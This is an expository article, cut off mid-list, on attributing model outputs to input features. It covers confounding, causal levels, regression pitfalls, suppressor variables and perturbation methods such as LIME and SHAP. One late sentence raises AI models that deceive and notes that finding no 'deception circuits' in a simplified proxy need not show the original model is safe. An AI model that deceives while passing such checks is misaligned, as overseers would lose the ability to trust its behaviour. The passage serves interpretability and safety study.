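# Correlational attribution of model outputs to input features and the limits of inferring mechanism

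## What it means to say that a feature drives an output

Attribution in AI means tracing a model's output to the things that produced it, usually by giving each a number. Researchers attribute outputs to parts of the input, examples in the training data, and components inside the model, such as neurons or layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that a separate research community formed around each of the three, although all use much the same techniques. Researchers change one of these things and observe the output, measure how fast the output changes under a tiny change, or fit a simple linear model to the complicated one. Many of the resulting numbers are correlations, regression coefficients, or closely related quantities.

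For example, an online forum might use a moderation model to find abusive messages. The model is a classifier that receives the text of a message and returns a score between 0 and 1. An analyst exports a month of messages with their scores and finds that long messages score higher than short ones. This could be because the model responds to length, or because it responds to hostility, which is more common in long messages on this forum.

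Suppose that 40% of long messages and 10% of short ones are hostile. A hostility-only model gives every hostile message 0.7 and every other message 0.1, whatever the length. Its outputs average 0.34 for long messages and 0.16 for short ones. A length-only model gives every long message 0.34 and every short one 0.16. An analyst who compares the averages for long and short messages finds a gap of 0.18 in both models.

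The example is hypothetical, but length does cause problems for real toxicity classifiers. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) excluded comments under 15 or over 300 characters, in line with earlier research on the limits of toxicity models for very short and very long text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tested two versions of a toxicity classifier for bias against comments that mention particular identity groups. The newer version was clearly less biased on short comments, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. Neither result shows that length by itself raises a toxicity score.

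### Three claims behind one verb

"Length drives the score" can mean at least three things.

Saying that length drives the output can be a claim about the world, namely that writing at length causes abuse. Perhaps people get angrier as they write, in which case a character limit would make the forum more civil. Whether this claim is true does not depend on the model.

Saying that length drives a model's score can mean that length causes the score. On this reading, a longer message would get a higher score even if it were no more hostile.

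Saying that length drives the score can also be a claim about mechanism, namely that part of the model represents length and the model uses that part to compute the score.

A claim about a model's output can be true even when the corresponding claim about the world is false. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, report that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, tends to give higher toxicity scores to comments that contain words such as "woman" or "gay". They trace this to the training data, which frequently mention those groups in a disrespectful way. By their account, the word "gay" does raise the score, although it does not make a comment abusive. As a result, people who write about their own identity find their comments censored.

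Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions about AI systems in a similar way. Some concern the causal structure of the world ("Why are most successful applicants male?"), some concern the causal structure of the model, such as questions about its internal architecture, and some concern a single decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?"). Karimi argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering all such questions. This thesis is strong partly because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. The sorting is useful whether or not one accepts the thesis.

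### Naming the quantity

A feature here is any described property of an input, a training example or an internal state that someone uses to explain an output. A message's features include its length, its hostility and the presence of the word "idiot". Length and hostility are high-level features because a person or a program computes or judges them from the raw text. The model receives the text as tokens, which are short chunks of text, and has no separate input for length or hostility. Changing a message's hostility therefore requires changing its words, which usually changes other properties of the message too.

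An attribution score is a number that assigns part of a model's output, or of its variation, to one feature. If a message scores 0.7 where the average message scores 0.2, a method might assign 0.45 of the difference to an insult and 0.05 to length. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against the habit of reading such scores as causal claims, such as "the insult caused 0.45 of the score". They write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that the results become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

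What an attribution score means depends on the estimand, the quantity that the method aims to estimate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. "The effect of length" can refer to at least two estimands. One is the gap in average score between long and short messages as users wrote them. The other is the average change in score when somebody lengthens a message without changing its hostility. Both equal 0.18 for the length-only model, but for the hostility-only model the gap is 0.18 and the change is zero.

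Hostility creates this discrepancy if it is a confounder, a factor that affects both the feature and the output and so makes them vary together. If angry people write more, then hostility lengthens messages and also raises their scores. (Had the causation run the other way, with long writing making people hostile, hostility would be a link in a chain from length to score instead of a confounder. The log could look exactly the same.)

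This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence and assumptions fix the estimand to one value. Given only the averages in the log, the effect of length on the score could be 0 or 0.18, or something else if the model mixes the two features. As Joshi and colleagues note, a correlation is equally consistent with causation and with a confounder. Another million messages of the same kind would measure the 0.18 gap more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible effects. That requires a different kind of data or a further assumption. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes in a question, some assumptions and some data, and returns whether the answer can be computed from them.

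### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Below, x stands for a long message, x′ for a short message, y for a high score, and y′ for a low score.

| Level | Question about the moderation model | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a high score, given that a message is long? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | How likely is a high score if someone makes the message long? | P(y \| do(x)) |
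| Counterfactual | This message was short and scored low. How likely is it that it would have scored high had it been long? | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) |

The "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside rather than observes, and yₓ is the output that would follow from setting the input to x. Pearl's *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* uses ordinary examples to explain why the levels do not reduce to one another. A shop cannot learn from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may behave differently under the new prices. A drug trial cannot by itself show what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, because nobody can go back and leave that patient untreated.

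The answers can even have opposite signs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Doctors mostly give a drug to patients with hypertension, which only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average. Resistance confounds the comparison in the records because it makes patients more likely both to get the drug and to survive.

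The counterfactual question is whether the patients who went without the drug would have fared differently had they taken it. About 2% of those who died would have lived, and roughly 90% of those who survived would have died. So the doctors were prescribing well, but giving the drug to everybody would kill most of the patients who survive without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this sort of gap is normal. They describe a system by a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and background factors. For almost all such models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level are not enough to answer questions at higher levels. Different sets of equations can produce identical records but give different results when someone overrides one of the equations. The hostility-only and length-only models are a simple example, since they produce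 the same averages in the log but different scores once someone lengthens messages.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) confirms that, without added assumptions, observation cannot settle every question about interventions. In a fully deterministic system, however, the results of interventions do settle the counterfactuals. A trained network is deterministic for a fixed input when its random sampling is switched off, so an analyst can rerun the same message with one thing changed, which no doctor can do with a patient.

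This is an advantage of studying AI models, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as "the same message, but longer", and many differently worded messages could qualify. Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's levels to the internals of language models and are more pessimistic about counterfactual claims there, which they regard as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

### The same regression on two kinds of data

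Suppose the analyst fits the simplest possible regression to the scores:

score = a + b × long + error

Here "long" is 1 for a long message and 0 for a short one. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a line, always sets b to the average score of the long messages minus the average score of the short ones. What we can infer about the model from b depends on how the messages came to be long or short.

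The month of exported messages is observational data, which records inputs and outputs as they occurred, with features varying together. If the forum runs the hostility-only model, b is 0.18, all of it due to hostility. Hostile messages score 0.6 higher than others, and the share of hostile messages is 30 percentage points higher among long ones, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The coefficient works well for predicting next month's scores from length as long as users keep their habits, but it is wrong as an estimate of how lengthening a message would change its score.

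Now the analyst takes 2,000 short messages and flips a coin for each. On heads she pads the message with neutral text until it counts as long, and on tails she leaves it alone. She then runs all the messages through the model and fits the same equation. This is designed data because she sets the feature herself, at random. Hostile messages are about equally common in both groups because the coin has no connection with hostility. For the hostility-only model, b is now zero apart from chance variation, and for the length-only model it is 0.18. Bareinboim and colleagues describe randomisation as replacing whatever normally determines the feature with a source of variation that is uncorrelated with everything else in the system.

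She could sometimes have saved herself the trouble by adding a column for hostility to the first regression. With a good measure of hostility, the coefficient on length in the hostility-only model would drop to zero. But she would be assuming that her measure is accurate and that long messages do not differ from short ones in some other way that affects the model's output, such as how much abuse they quote from other people. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. With the coin, the analyst relies on a procedure she controls instead of a guess about how people write.

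It does not remove every assumption. Her result is an average over these particular messages and this padding. Because length is a high-level feature, the padding may also change tone or topic, and the coin flip does not remove that kind of confounding.

Experiments on a model are cheap compared with those in medicine, but people often have to rely on observational data because they can't run such experiments or because the experiments wouldn't answer their question. An outside auditor, for example, may have logs but no access to the model. A question about the world, such as whether long writing makes people hostile, would require an experiment on people.

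### What a mechanism adds

Suppose the padding experiment shows that length raises the score. This would support the claim about the output but leave the claim about mechanism open. The word "mechanism" needs some care because people use it loosely.

Philosophers of science most often cite the account of mechanism in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000). It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Its main examples come from biology. In one, a nerve cell signals another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the receiving cell's charge. If a mechanism is drawn as A→B→C, the arrows represent the activities that explain the change, and an arrow with no known activity is a gap in the explanation. The paper calls it "artificial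 and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its properties, its inputs and outputs, and its changes of state.

Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) defines a mechanism in terms of intervention instead. A mechanism has parts, each part follows a generalisation that still holds when someone intervenes, and one part's behaviour can in principle be changed without changing the others. His full condition, quoted in the blog post *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011), also requires a model of a mechanism to let us see how the overall output would vary if someone altered a component or its input. Philosophers have not agreed on one definition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they have mostly stopped looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Woodward's version is probably the more useful of the two for AI models, because researchers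 can alter the parts of a network.

Two moderation models could both score padded messages 0.18 higher but for different reasons. One counts tokens internally and uses the count in its score. The other has no such count, but it adds a tiny amount to the score for every ordinary word, so longer messages score higher. Padding messages with strings of digits that add nothing to the second model's score would distinguish the two, because only the first model's score would rise. The models also need different repairs. An engineer can remove the token count from the first model, but she would have to change how the second weighs words. An input-output effect describes what happened under the changes that someone tried, while knowing the mechanism lets us predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried yet, including changes to the model itself. If two models returned identical scores on every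 possible message, no experiment on inputs could reveal that they worked differently inside.

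## Correlations and regression coefficients as summaries of a model

An analyst studying a model from outside usually starts with a table that has one row per input, one column per feature and a column for the output. She can summarise it with a few standard statistics. Below, x is a feature, y is the model's output, and the covariance Cov(x, y) is the average product of their deviations from their means.

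| Summary | How to compute it | What it estimates about the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | Cov(x, y) divided by both standard deviations | How closely the output follows a straight line in x across these inputs, from −1 to 1 |
| One-variable slope | Cov(x, y) / Var(x) | The average difference in output between inputs one unit apart in x, with everything else differing as it usually does |
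| Multiple-regression coefficient | Least-squares fit of y on several features at once | The same difference among inputs that match on the other features in the regression |
| Logistic coefficient | Fit of the log odds of a yes-or-no output | The difference in log odds for one unit of x. Raising e to this power gives the odds ratio |
| R-squared | 1 minus (variance of the errors / variance of y) | The share of the output's variation across these inputs that the fitted line reproduces |

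If x and y are both standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the slope equals the correlation r. With a single feature, R-squared equals r².

Researchers use logistic regression for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a chatbot refuses a request. They fit it both to people's choices between two answers and to decisions on randomised prompts. Its coefficients describe changes in the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A coefficient of 0.7 means that a one-unit increase in the feature is associated with roughly double the odds, which corresponds to a refusal rate rising from 20% to 33%, or from 50% to 67%.

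Unlike a linear coefficient, a logistic coefficient can shrink when the analyst omits a feature that is independent of the one she is measuring. Suppose politeness multiplies a chatbot's odds of complying by 9 for both risky and ordinary requests. It raises compliance from 10% to 50% on risky requests and from 50% to 90% on ordinary ones. In an equal mix of the two, compliance rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of only 5.4. An analyst who left riskiness out of the regression would therefore get a smaller coefficient even if she had randomised politeness.

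*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) defines linear coefficients as those of the best linear approximation to the output's actual dependence on the features. This definition works for a neural network, which need not follow the true straight-line law with random noise that textbooks often assume. The errors then have two parts. Nonlinearity is the gap between the line and the average output at given feature values, and noise is the scatter around that average. If a model is deterministic and the regression includes all its inputs, there is no noise and all the error is nonlinearity. If the features are high-level ones such as length, the noise comes from everything else about the text that affects the score.

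When a model is nonlinear, the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to its outputs can vary from one sample of inputs to the next, even if the model always returns the same output for the same input. The usual standard errors assume linearity and can be badly wrong. In data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.8 for industrial land use. It fell to about 1.5, below the usual cut-off of about 2, when they used standard errors that allow for nonlinearity. An analyst of an AI model can also allow for nonlinearity by resampling her inputs and refitting the regression many times.

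### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose x₁ is the length of a forum message and x₂ is its hostility, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. A moderation model computes f = x₂ and does not use length.

An analyst who regresses f on length alone gets a slope of

Cov(x₁, f) / Var(x₁) = Cov(x₁, x₂) / 1 = 0.8

and an R-squared of 0.8² = 0.64. She could truthfully report that length accounts for 64% of the variation in scores. But if she took a message and changed only its length, the score would not move.

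Now she puts both features in the regression. The least-squares coefficients b₁ and b₂ have to make the prediction's covariance with each feature equal to the output's covariance with that feature:

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.8

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 1

The top equation gives b₁ = 0.8 − 0.8b₂. Substituting this into the other gives 0.64 + 0.36b₂ = 1, so b₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0, which are the model's own coefficients.

The same calculation works for any linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. If the analyst leaves out x₂, the slope on x₁ is

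Cov(x₁, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂) / Var(x₁) = β₁ + β₂δ

where δ is the slope from regressing x₂ on x₁. The extra term β₂δ is the omitted-variable bias. Here it is 1 × 0.8. The 0.18 gap that the hostility-only model produced in the forum's log was entirely this bias.

The bias is zero if the omitted feature has no effect on the output or is uncorrelated with the included one. The bias can also hide a real effect. If the model computed f = −0.8x₁ + x₂, the slope on length alone would be −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, and length would look irrelevant even though the model gives it a negative weight.

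### Collinearity

The regression recovered 0 and 1 exactly because the model is exactly linear and the analyst measured both features perfectly. Real data leave errors around the line, and collinearity makes the coefficients more sensitive to them. The regression can separate length from hostility only through messages where the two differ. At a correlation of 0.8, hostility already accounts for 64% of the variance in length, which leaves 36% to work with. The variance of each estimated coefficient therefore grows by the variance inflation factor:

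VIF = 1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8

With more than two features, the R-squared from regressing one feature on all the others replaces r².

Suppose the analyst has 100 messages and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.05 if the features were uncorrelated, 0.08 if their correlation were 0.8 (a VIF of about 2.8), and 0.35 if it were 0.99 (a VIF of about 50). She could offset a VIF of 2.8 by collecting 2.8 times as many messages, but more data of the same kind would not reduce omitted-variable bias.

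More data doesn't help if two features are exact copies. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, any pair of coefficients that add up to 1 reproduces f = x₂ perfectly, including (0, 1), (1, 0) and (5, −4). The variance inflation factor is infinite. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) excludes perfect collinearity from its theory because the coefficients are then not identifiable, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on rankings of collinear features. Some software drops one of the columns, and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the weight evenly, but these conventions give no information about the model. The analyst has to find or create inputs in which the two features differ.

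### Suppressor variables

Besides ignoring a feature that correlates with its output, a model can use a feature that does not. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe how brain researchers commonly train a linear classifier to recognise a mental state from recordings at many channels, then treat the channels with large weights as the places where the brain activity of interest occurs.

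In their simplest example, one channel records a signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another channel records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, which recovers it exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on x₁, although x₂ contains none of the signal. If s and d are independent, x₂ has zero correlation with both the target and the predictor's output, since both equal s. Regressing the output on x₂ alone would therefore give a slope of zero, yet raising x₂ by one unit while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by one.

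Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good diagnostic model uses age to correct the reading, so age gets a weight even though it is not associated with the disease.

The size of the weight can also mislead. Under the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a sensor that picks up the heartbeat at a tenth of its strength would get a weight of −10. Haufe and colleagues also construct a two-class problem where the optimal classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. In their sample, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the uninformative channel 0.04, but the weighted combination reaches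 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should have been removed.

They fix this by converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a classifier with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and that output. In the heartbeat example, the pattern for x₂ is zero, which is correct if the aim is to locate the signal. They show that one can interpret the weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated with one another, which is hardly ever true of real brain recordings.

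The conversion shows where the signal is but loses information about what the model uses. For the moderation model f = x₂, the weights are 0 on length and 1 on hostility, but the pattern is 0.8 and 1. Length gets a large value although the model ignores it. According to *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023), this happens because the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two models that make the same predictions on the data get the same pattern, even if one gives zero weight to a channel the other relies on.

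When a model is linear in its inputs, the weight on an input shows whether the model uses it, while a correlation shows whether the input and the output vary together. The moderation model's output is correlated with a feature the model doesn't use, and the heartbeat predictor relies on a feature that has no correlation with its output.

The distinction also matters for more elaborate attribution methods. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how a range of methods behave on a two-feature problem of this kind. Gradients, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy), SHAP and LIME all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The methods that give it exactly zero, including the activation pattern, all explicitly use how the features vary together in the data.

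Wilming and colleagues count the non-zero scores as failures because their tentative definition of importance requires a feature to be statistically associated with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise treats credit to suppressors as a false positive. That is reasonable for a pathologist who wants to know which features of a tissue sample indicate disease. But an auditor who wants to know what would change the model's output should want the suppressor to get credit, because changing it changes the output. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is linear and that real suppressors are rarely perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

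### Confounding in a model that is open to inspection

We can read the weight on x₂ in these examples because x₂ is an input to the model, but a text classifier has no weight for hostility. An analyst could inspect every parameter of the moderation model and still have a confounding problem, because her regressors are her own descriptions of the text rather than the model's inputs.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use image classifiers to explain how confounding arises. A classifier's output depends only on the pixels, so nothing can confound the relation between the two. Confounding becomes possible when an analyst replaces the pixels with a list of named features, because the list may be incomplete. If lighting affects the classifier and also varies with the type of scene, an analyst who doesn't record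 lighting will attribute its effect to the scene. A disease can also cause confounding by producing several findings on an X-ray. The classifier might respond to only one of them, but the others would still correlate with its output.

Their solution is causal discovery, which uses patterns of statistical independence to work out which causal structures are possible. It requires the model's outputs but no access to the model itself:

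1. Label each image with high-level features and record the classifier's output.
2. Rule out in advance that the output causes any of the features, since a classification can't change what is in the picture.
3. Run an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI). It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever a test finds the two independent, either overall or among images that match on other features.
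4. Apply a set of rules that turn the remaining links into arrows where only some hidden structures could have produced the observed pattern.
5. Read the links to the output. An arrow from a feature to the output marks a cause. A double-headed arrow means that the feature is not a cause and that some unrecorded factor affects both. A circle at the feature's end marks a possible cause for which the data can't rule out confounding.
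6. Repeat on resampled data and count how often each feature comes out as a cause or possible cause.

The method assumes that the true label influences the features, the features determine the pixels apart from random variation, and the pixels determine the output. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables look independent only if the causal structure makes them so, not because two effects happen to cancel. The model f = −0.8x₁ + x₂ above would violate this, because length affects the score but has no correlation with it. Finally, the method assumes that no feature is an exact function of another.

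Sani and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier whose causes they knew. They generated images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, and built the classifier so that its output depended only on the two kinds of bar. Then they left horizontal bars out of the list of features. Triangles correlated with the output because they appeared more often alongside horizontal bars. FCI nevertheless gave triangles a double-headed arrow, correctly indicating that they were not a cause and that a cause was missing from the list. It marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

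Circles made triangles more likely in these images, so if triangles affected the output, circles would also be associated with the output. They aren't, so the remaining explanation for the link between triangles and the output is a hidden common cause.

They also applied the method to two image classifiers trained on real data. For a bird classifier with 87% test accuracy, the most stable causes or possible causes among 26 features were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier with 75% accuracy, they were infiltration, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Masses and nodules were not among the most stable.

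These results are weaker evidence than the simulation. Nobody knows what the two classifiers use. The paper cites the three findings' clinical relevance to pneumonia as reassurance, but a classifier can reach the right diagnosis without using them. The 120 comparison X-rays also came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every finding in the dataset belongs to a pneumonia case. This selection could itself create associations between the findings and the classifier's output.

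Sani and colleagues note that the method may also tell us little. If the data can't rule out confounding for any link, every link stays ambiguous, and we learn only that the chosen features and assumptions were insufficient.

An auditor who can edit the inputs can test the model's response more directly, without assuming faithfulness. Sani and colleagues recount that Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. When users crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". One edited picture can't measure an average effect, and crude recolouring may change more than skin colour.

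### Treating each input as a treatment

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) use a different tradition of causal inference, the potential-outcomes framework. A potential outcome is the output a case would have if a feature took a given value. The average causal effect is the average difference between two such outputs, only one of which appears in the data for each case.

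They take each input feature in turn as the "treatment", like a drug in a medical study, and estimate its effect in two stages. First, they weight the cases so that the treatment is no longer related to the other features. On the forum, this would mean giving extra weight to long polite messages and short hostile ones until length no longer predicted hostility. Then they fit the output to the treatment on the weighted data and keep the effects that differ significantly from zero.

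The framework needs four assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded output is the potential outcome for the value that the feature actually had.
- **Positivity:** every value of the treatment can occur alongside every combination of the other features.
- **Stable treatment:** one case's treatment doesn't affect another case's outcome, and the treatment comes in only one version.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the data include every confounder.

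Observational data can't verify the last of these assumptions, as Khademi and Honavar acknowledge. It is plausible if the features are all of the model's inputs, but much less plausible for high-level features. The assumption of one version is also doubtful for high-level features, since there are many ways to make a message hostile.

Khademi and Honavar compared six ways of computing the weights. On synthetic data with 12 features, of which only three determined the true label, all six found significant effects for those three in a trained neural network. They report that the other nine had no effect, but in their results the twelfth feature has p = 0.04 under four of the six methods, below their threshold of 0.05. This may be chance, since nine independent tests of features with no effect would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The effect may also be real, because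 a trained network can learn a slight dependence on a feature that is irrelevant to the label.

The estimated effect sizes are less reassuring, with the first feature's ranging from 0.62 to 2.53 depending on the method. In these data the three relevant features are all near 1 or all near −1, so cases with one high and another low almost never occur. Positivity therefore fails in practice, and the methods have to extrapolate to combinations with little or no data.

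The same difficulty seems to affect their analysis of a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements. All six methods estimated the effect of age at between 15 and 17. But their estimates for Jitter:RAP, a measure of irregularity in the voice, ranged from about −4,800 to 23,800. In five of the six methods, the estimate for Jitter:RAP nearly cancels the one for another measure, Jitter:DDP. This is typical of inputs that are nearly copies of each other, because the data determine their combined contribution far more precisely than the contribution of either one alone.

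Khademi and Honavar advise trusting an effect when the six methods largely agree. Agreement is a sensible check on the weighting, but all six methods assume unconfoundedness and would tend to share the bias from a missing confounder. Sani and colleagues allow for missing confounders, but their approach gives no effect sizes and may leave many links ambiguous. It is still the safer starting point for an analyst who has only logs of high-level features, because she can rarely assume that her list of features is complete.

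### R-squared when the inputs change

A high R-squared means that a regression reproduces most of the variation in the model's output on inputs like those in the data, but the model may not use the features in the regression. If length and hostility were perfectly correlated in the data, a regression on length alone could have an R-squared of 1 even if the model used only hostility.

The difference matters once the inputs change. Suppose the analyst keeps her line, 0.8 × length, as a surrogate for f = x₂. Its R-squared is 0.64 while the correlation between length and hostility is 0.8. If users start writing long, friendly messages and the correlation drops to zero, the model stays the same, but the variance of the line's errors rises from 0.36 to 1.64 and its R-squared falls to −0.64. The line then predicts scores less accurately than using the average score every time.

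Nonlinearity can cause the same failure even if the regression includes every input. Suppose a model computes f = x². If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and an R-squared of 0.94. Between −1 and 0, the slope is −1 and the R-squared is the same. Between −1 and 1, the slope and R-squared are both zero even though x completely determines the output, so a low R-squared doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) makes the general point that the best line through a curve depends on where the data lie.

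Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar failures in simplified versions of real networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified each network by reducing some of its internal representations to as few as four dimensions. On bracket structures seen in training, the simplified and original networks made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, the original networks remained almost perfect, but the simplified ones often made different predictions.

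The errors sometimes went the other way. A different simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket, did slightly better than the original network on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models trained on computer code when they tested them on unfamiliar programming languages. These simplifications altered the networks' internals rather than regressing outputs on input features, but their close agreement with the originals on familiar inputs was misleading in the same way as a high R-squared.

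Joshi and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a scientific hypothesis that should predict when the model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour. The analyst could test her surrogate this way by collecting long, friendly messages and using it to predict their scores before she runs the model. Safety claims need such tests because the most concerning inputs may be rare in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified proxy could conclude that the original model is safe. If the data used to fit and test the proxy contained no situations that prompt deception, a near-perfect match between the proxy and the model would not show that the model is safe.

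## Attribution by removing parts of the input: LIME, SHAP and ContextCite

Logs rarely contain two inputs that differ in only one respect, but anyone who can run the model can create such pairs. LIME, SHAP and ContextCite automate this. Each takes a single input, removes parts of it in many combinations, runs the model on the altered versions and fits a linear model to the results. Its weights are the attribution scores.

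Like the padding experiment on the moderation model, these methods are therefore regressions on designed data, which avoids confounding. The scores still depend on how the regression weights the removals and on what replaces each removed part.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. To explain why a forum message scored 0.7, it would proceed as follows:

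1. Split the message into d parts, such as words.
2. Draw random masks. A mask z is a row of d ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a word and 0 removes it.
3. Run the model on each altered message and record its score, f(z).
4. Give each altered message a weight π(z) that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Choose the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first term is an ordinary weighted regression. The second is the Lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient and so drives many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer words in the explanation.

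The weights π(z) make the explanation local, meaning that it describes the model's behaviour near this message rather than in general. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) points out that LIME's users choose these weights heuristically. No principle determines how quickly the weight should fall as more words are removed, although the choice can change the scores.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017 to settle this choice. They started from properties that scores should have and showed that only one set of scores has them all. These are the Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

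Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. To see what this means, imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order. The second bracket is the change in output when i arrives, and the first is the probability that exactly the features in S arrived before it. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes on arrival.

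Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅)

They are also linear. If one model's output is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores:

φᵢ(av + bu) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(u)

For example, if a forum averages the outputs of two classifiers, the scores for a message are the averages of the two classifiers' scores. (Completeness and linearity look harmless, but they are also the premises of impossibility theorems about what such scores can reveal.)

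Computing the formula directly takes 2ᵈ values of v, which is more than a billion for a 30-word message. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same numbers come from a weighted regression like LIME's, with these weights:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. With four features, a set of one or three features gets a weight of 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear fit must match the model exactly on those two sets. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by running this regression on a sample of the sets.

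Different weights can give very different scores for the same model. Suppose a message contains three insults, and the moderation model returns 0.7 if at least one is present and 0.1 if none is. There are eight ways to keep or remove the insults.

| Weights on the eight versions | Score for each insult | R-squared over all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original and the versions with one insult removed | 0 | −0.14 |
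| Shapley weights | 0.20 | −0.90 |
| Equal weights | 0.15 | 0.43 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Removing one insult doesn't change the output, so a strictly local method gives each insult zero. Completeness requires the three Shapley values to add up to the whole drop of 0.6. With equal weights, the score is the average effect of an insult when each of the others has a 50% chance of being present. The Shapley line has a negative R-squared because Shapley values are calculated to divide up the drop, not to predict the output after a random deletion.

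### ContextCite

Language models often answer questions from documents in their prompt, and a user may want to know which passages led to a particular claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and says something false, no passage supports the claim, but the misread sentence caused it. ContextCite looks for causes:

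1. Split the documents into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random masks that keep or delete each source independently with probability 1/2.
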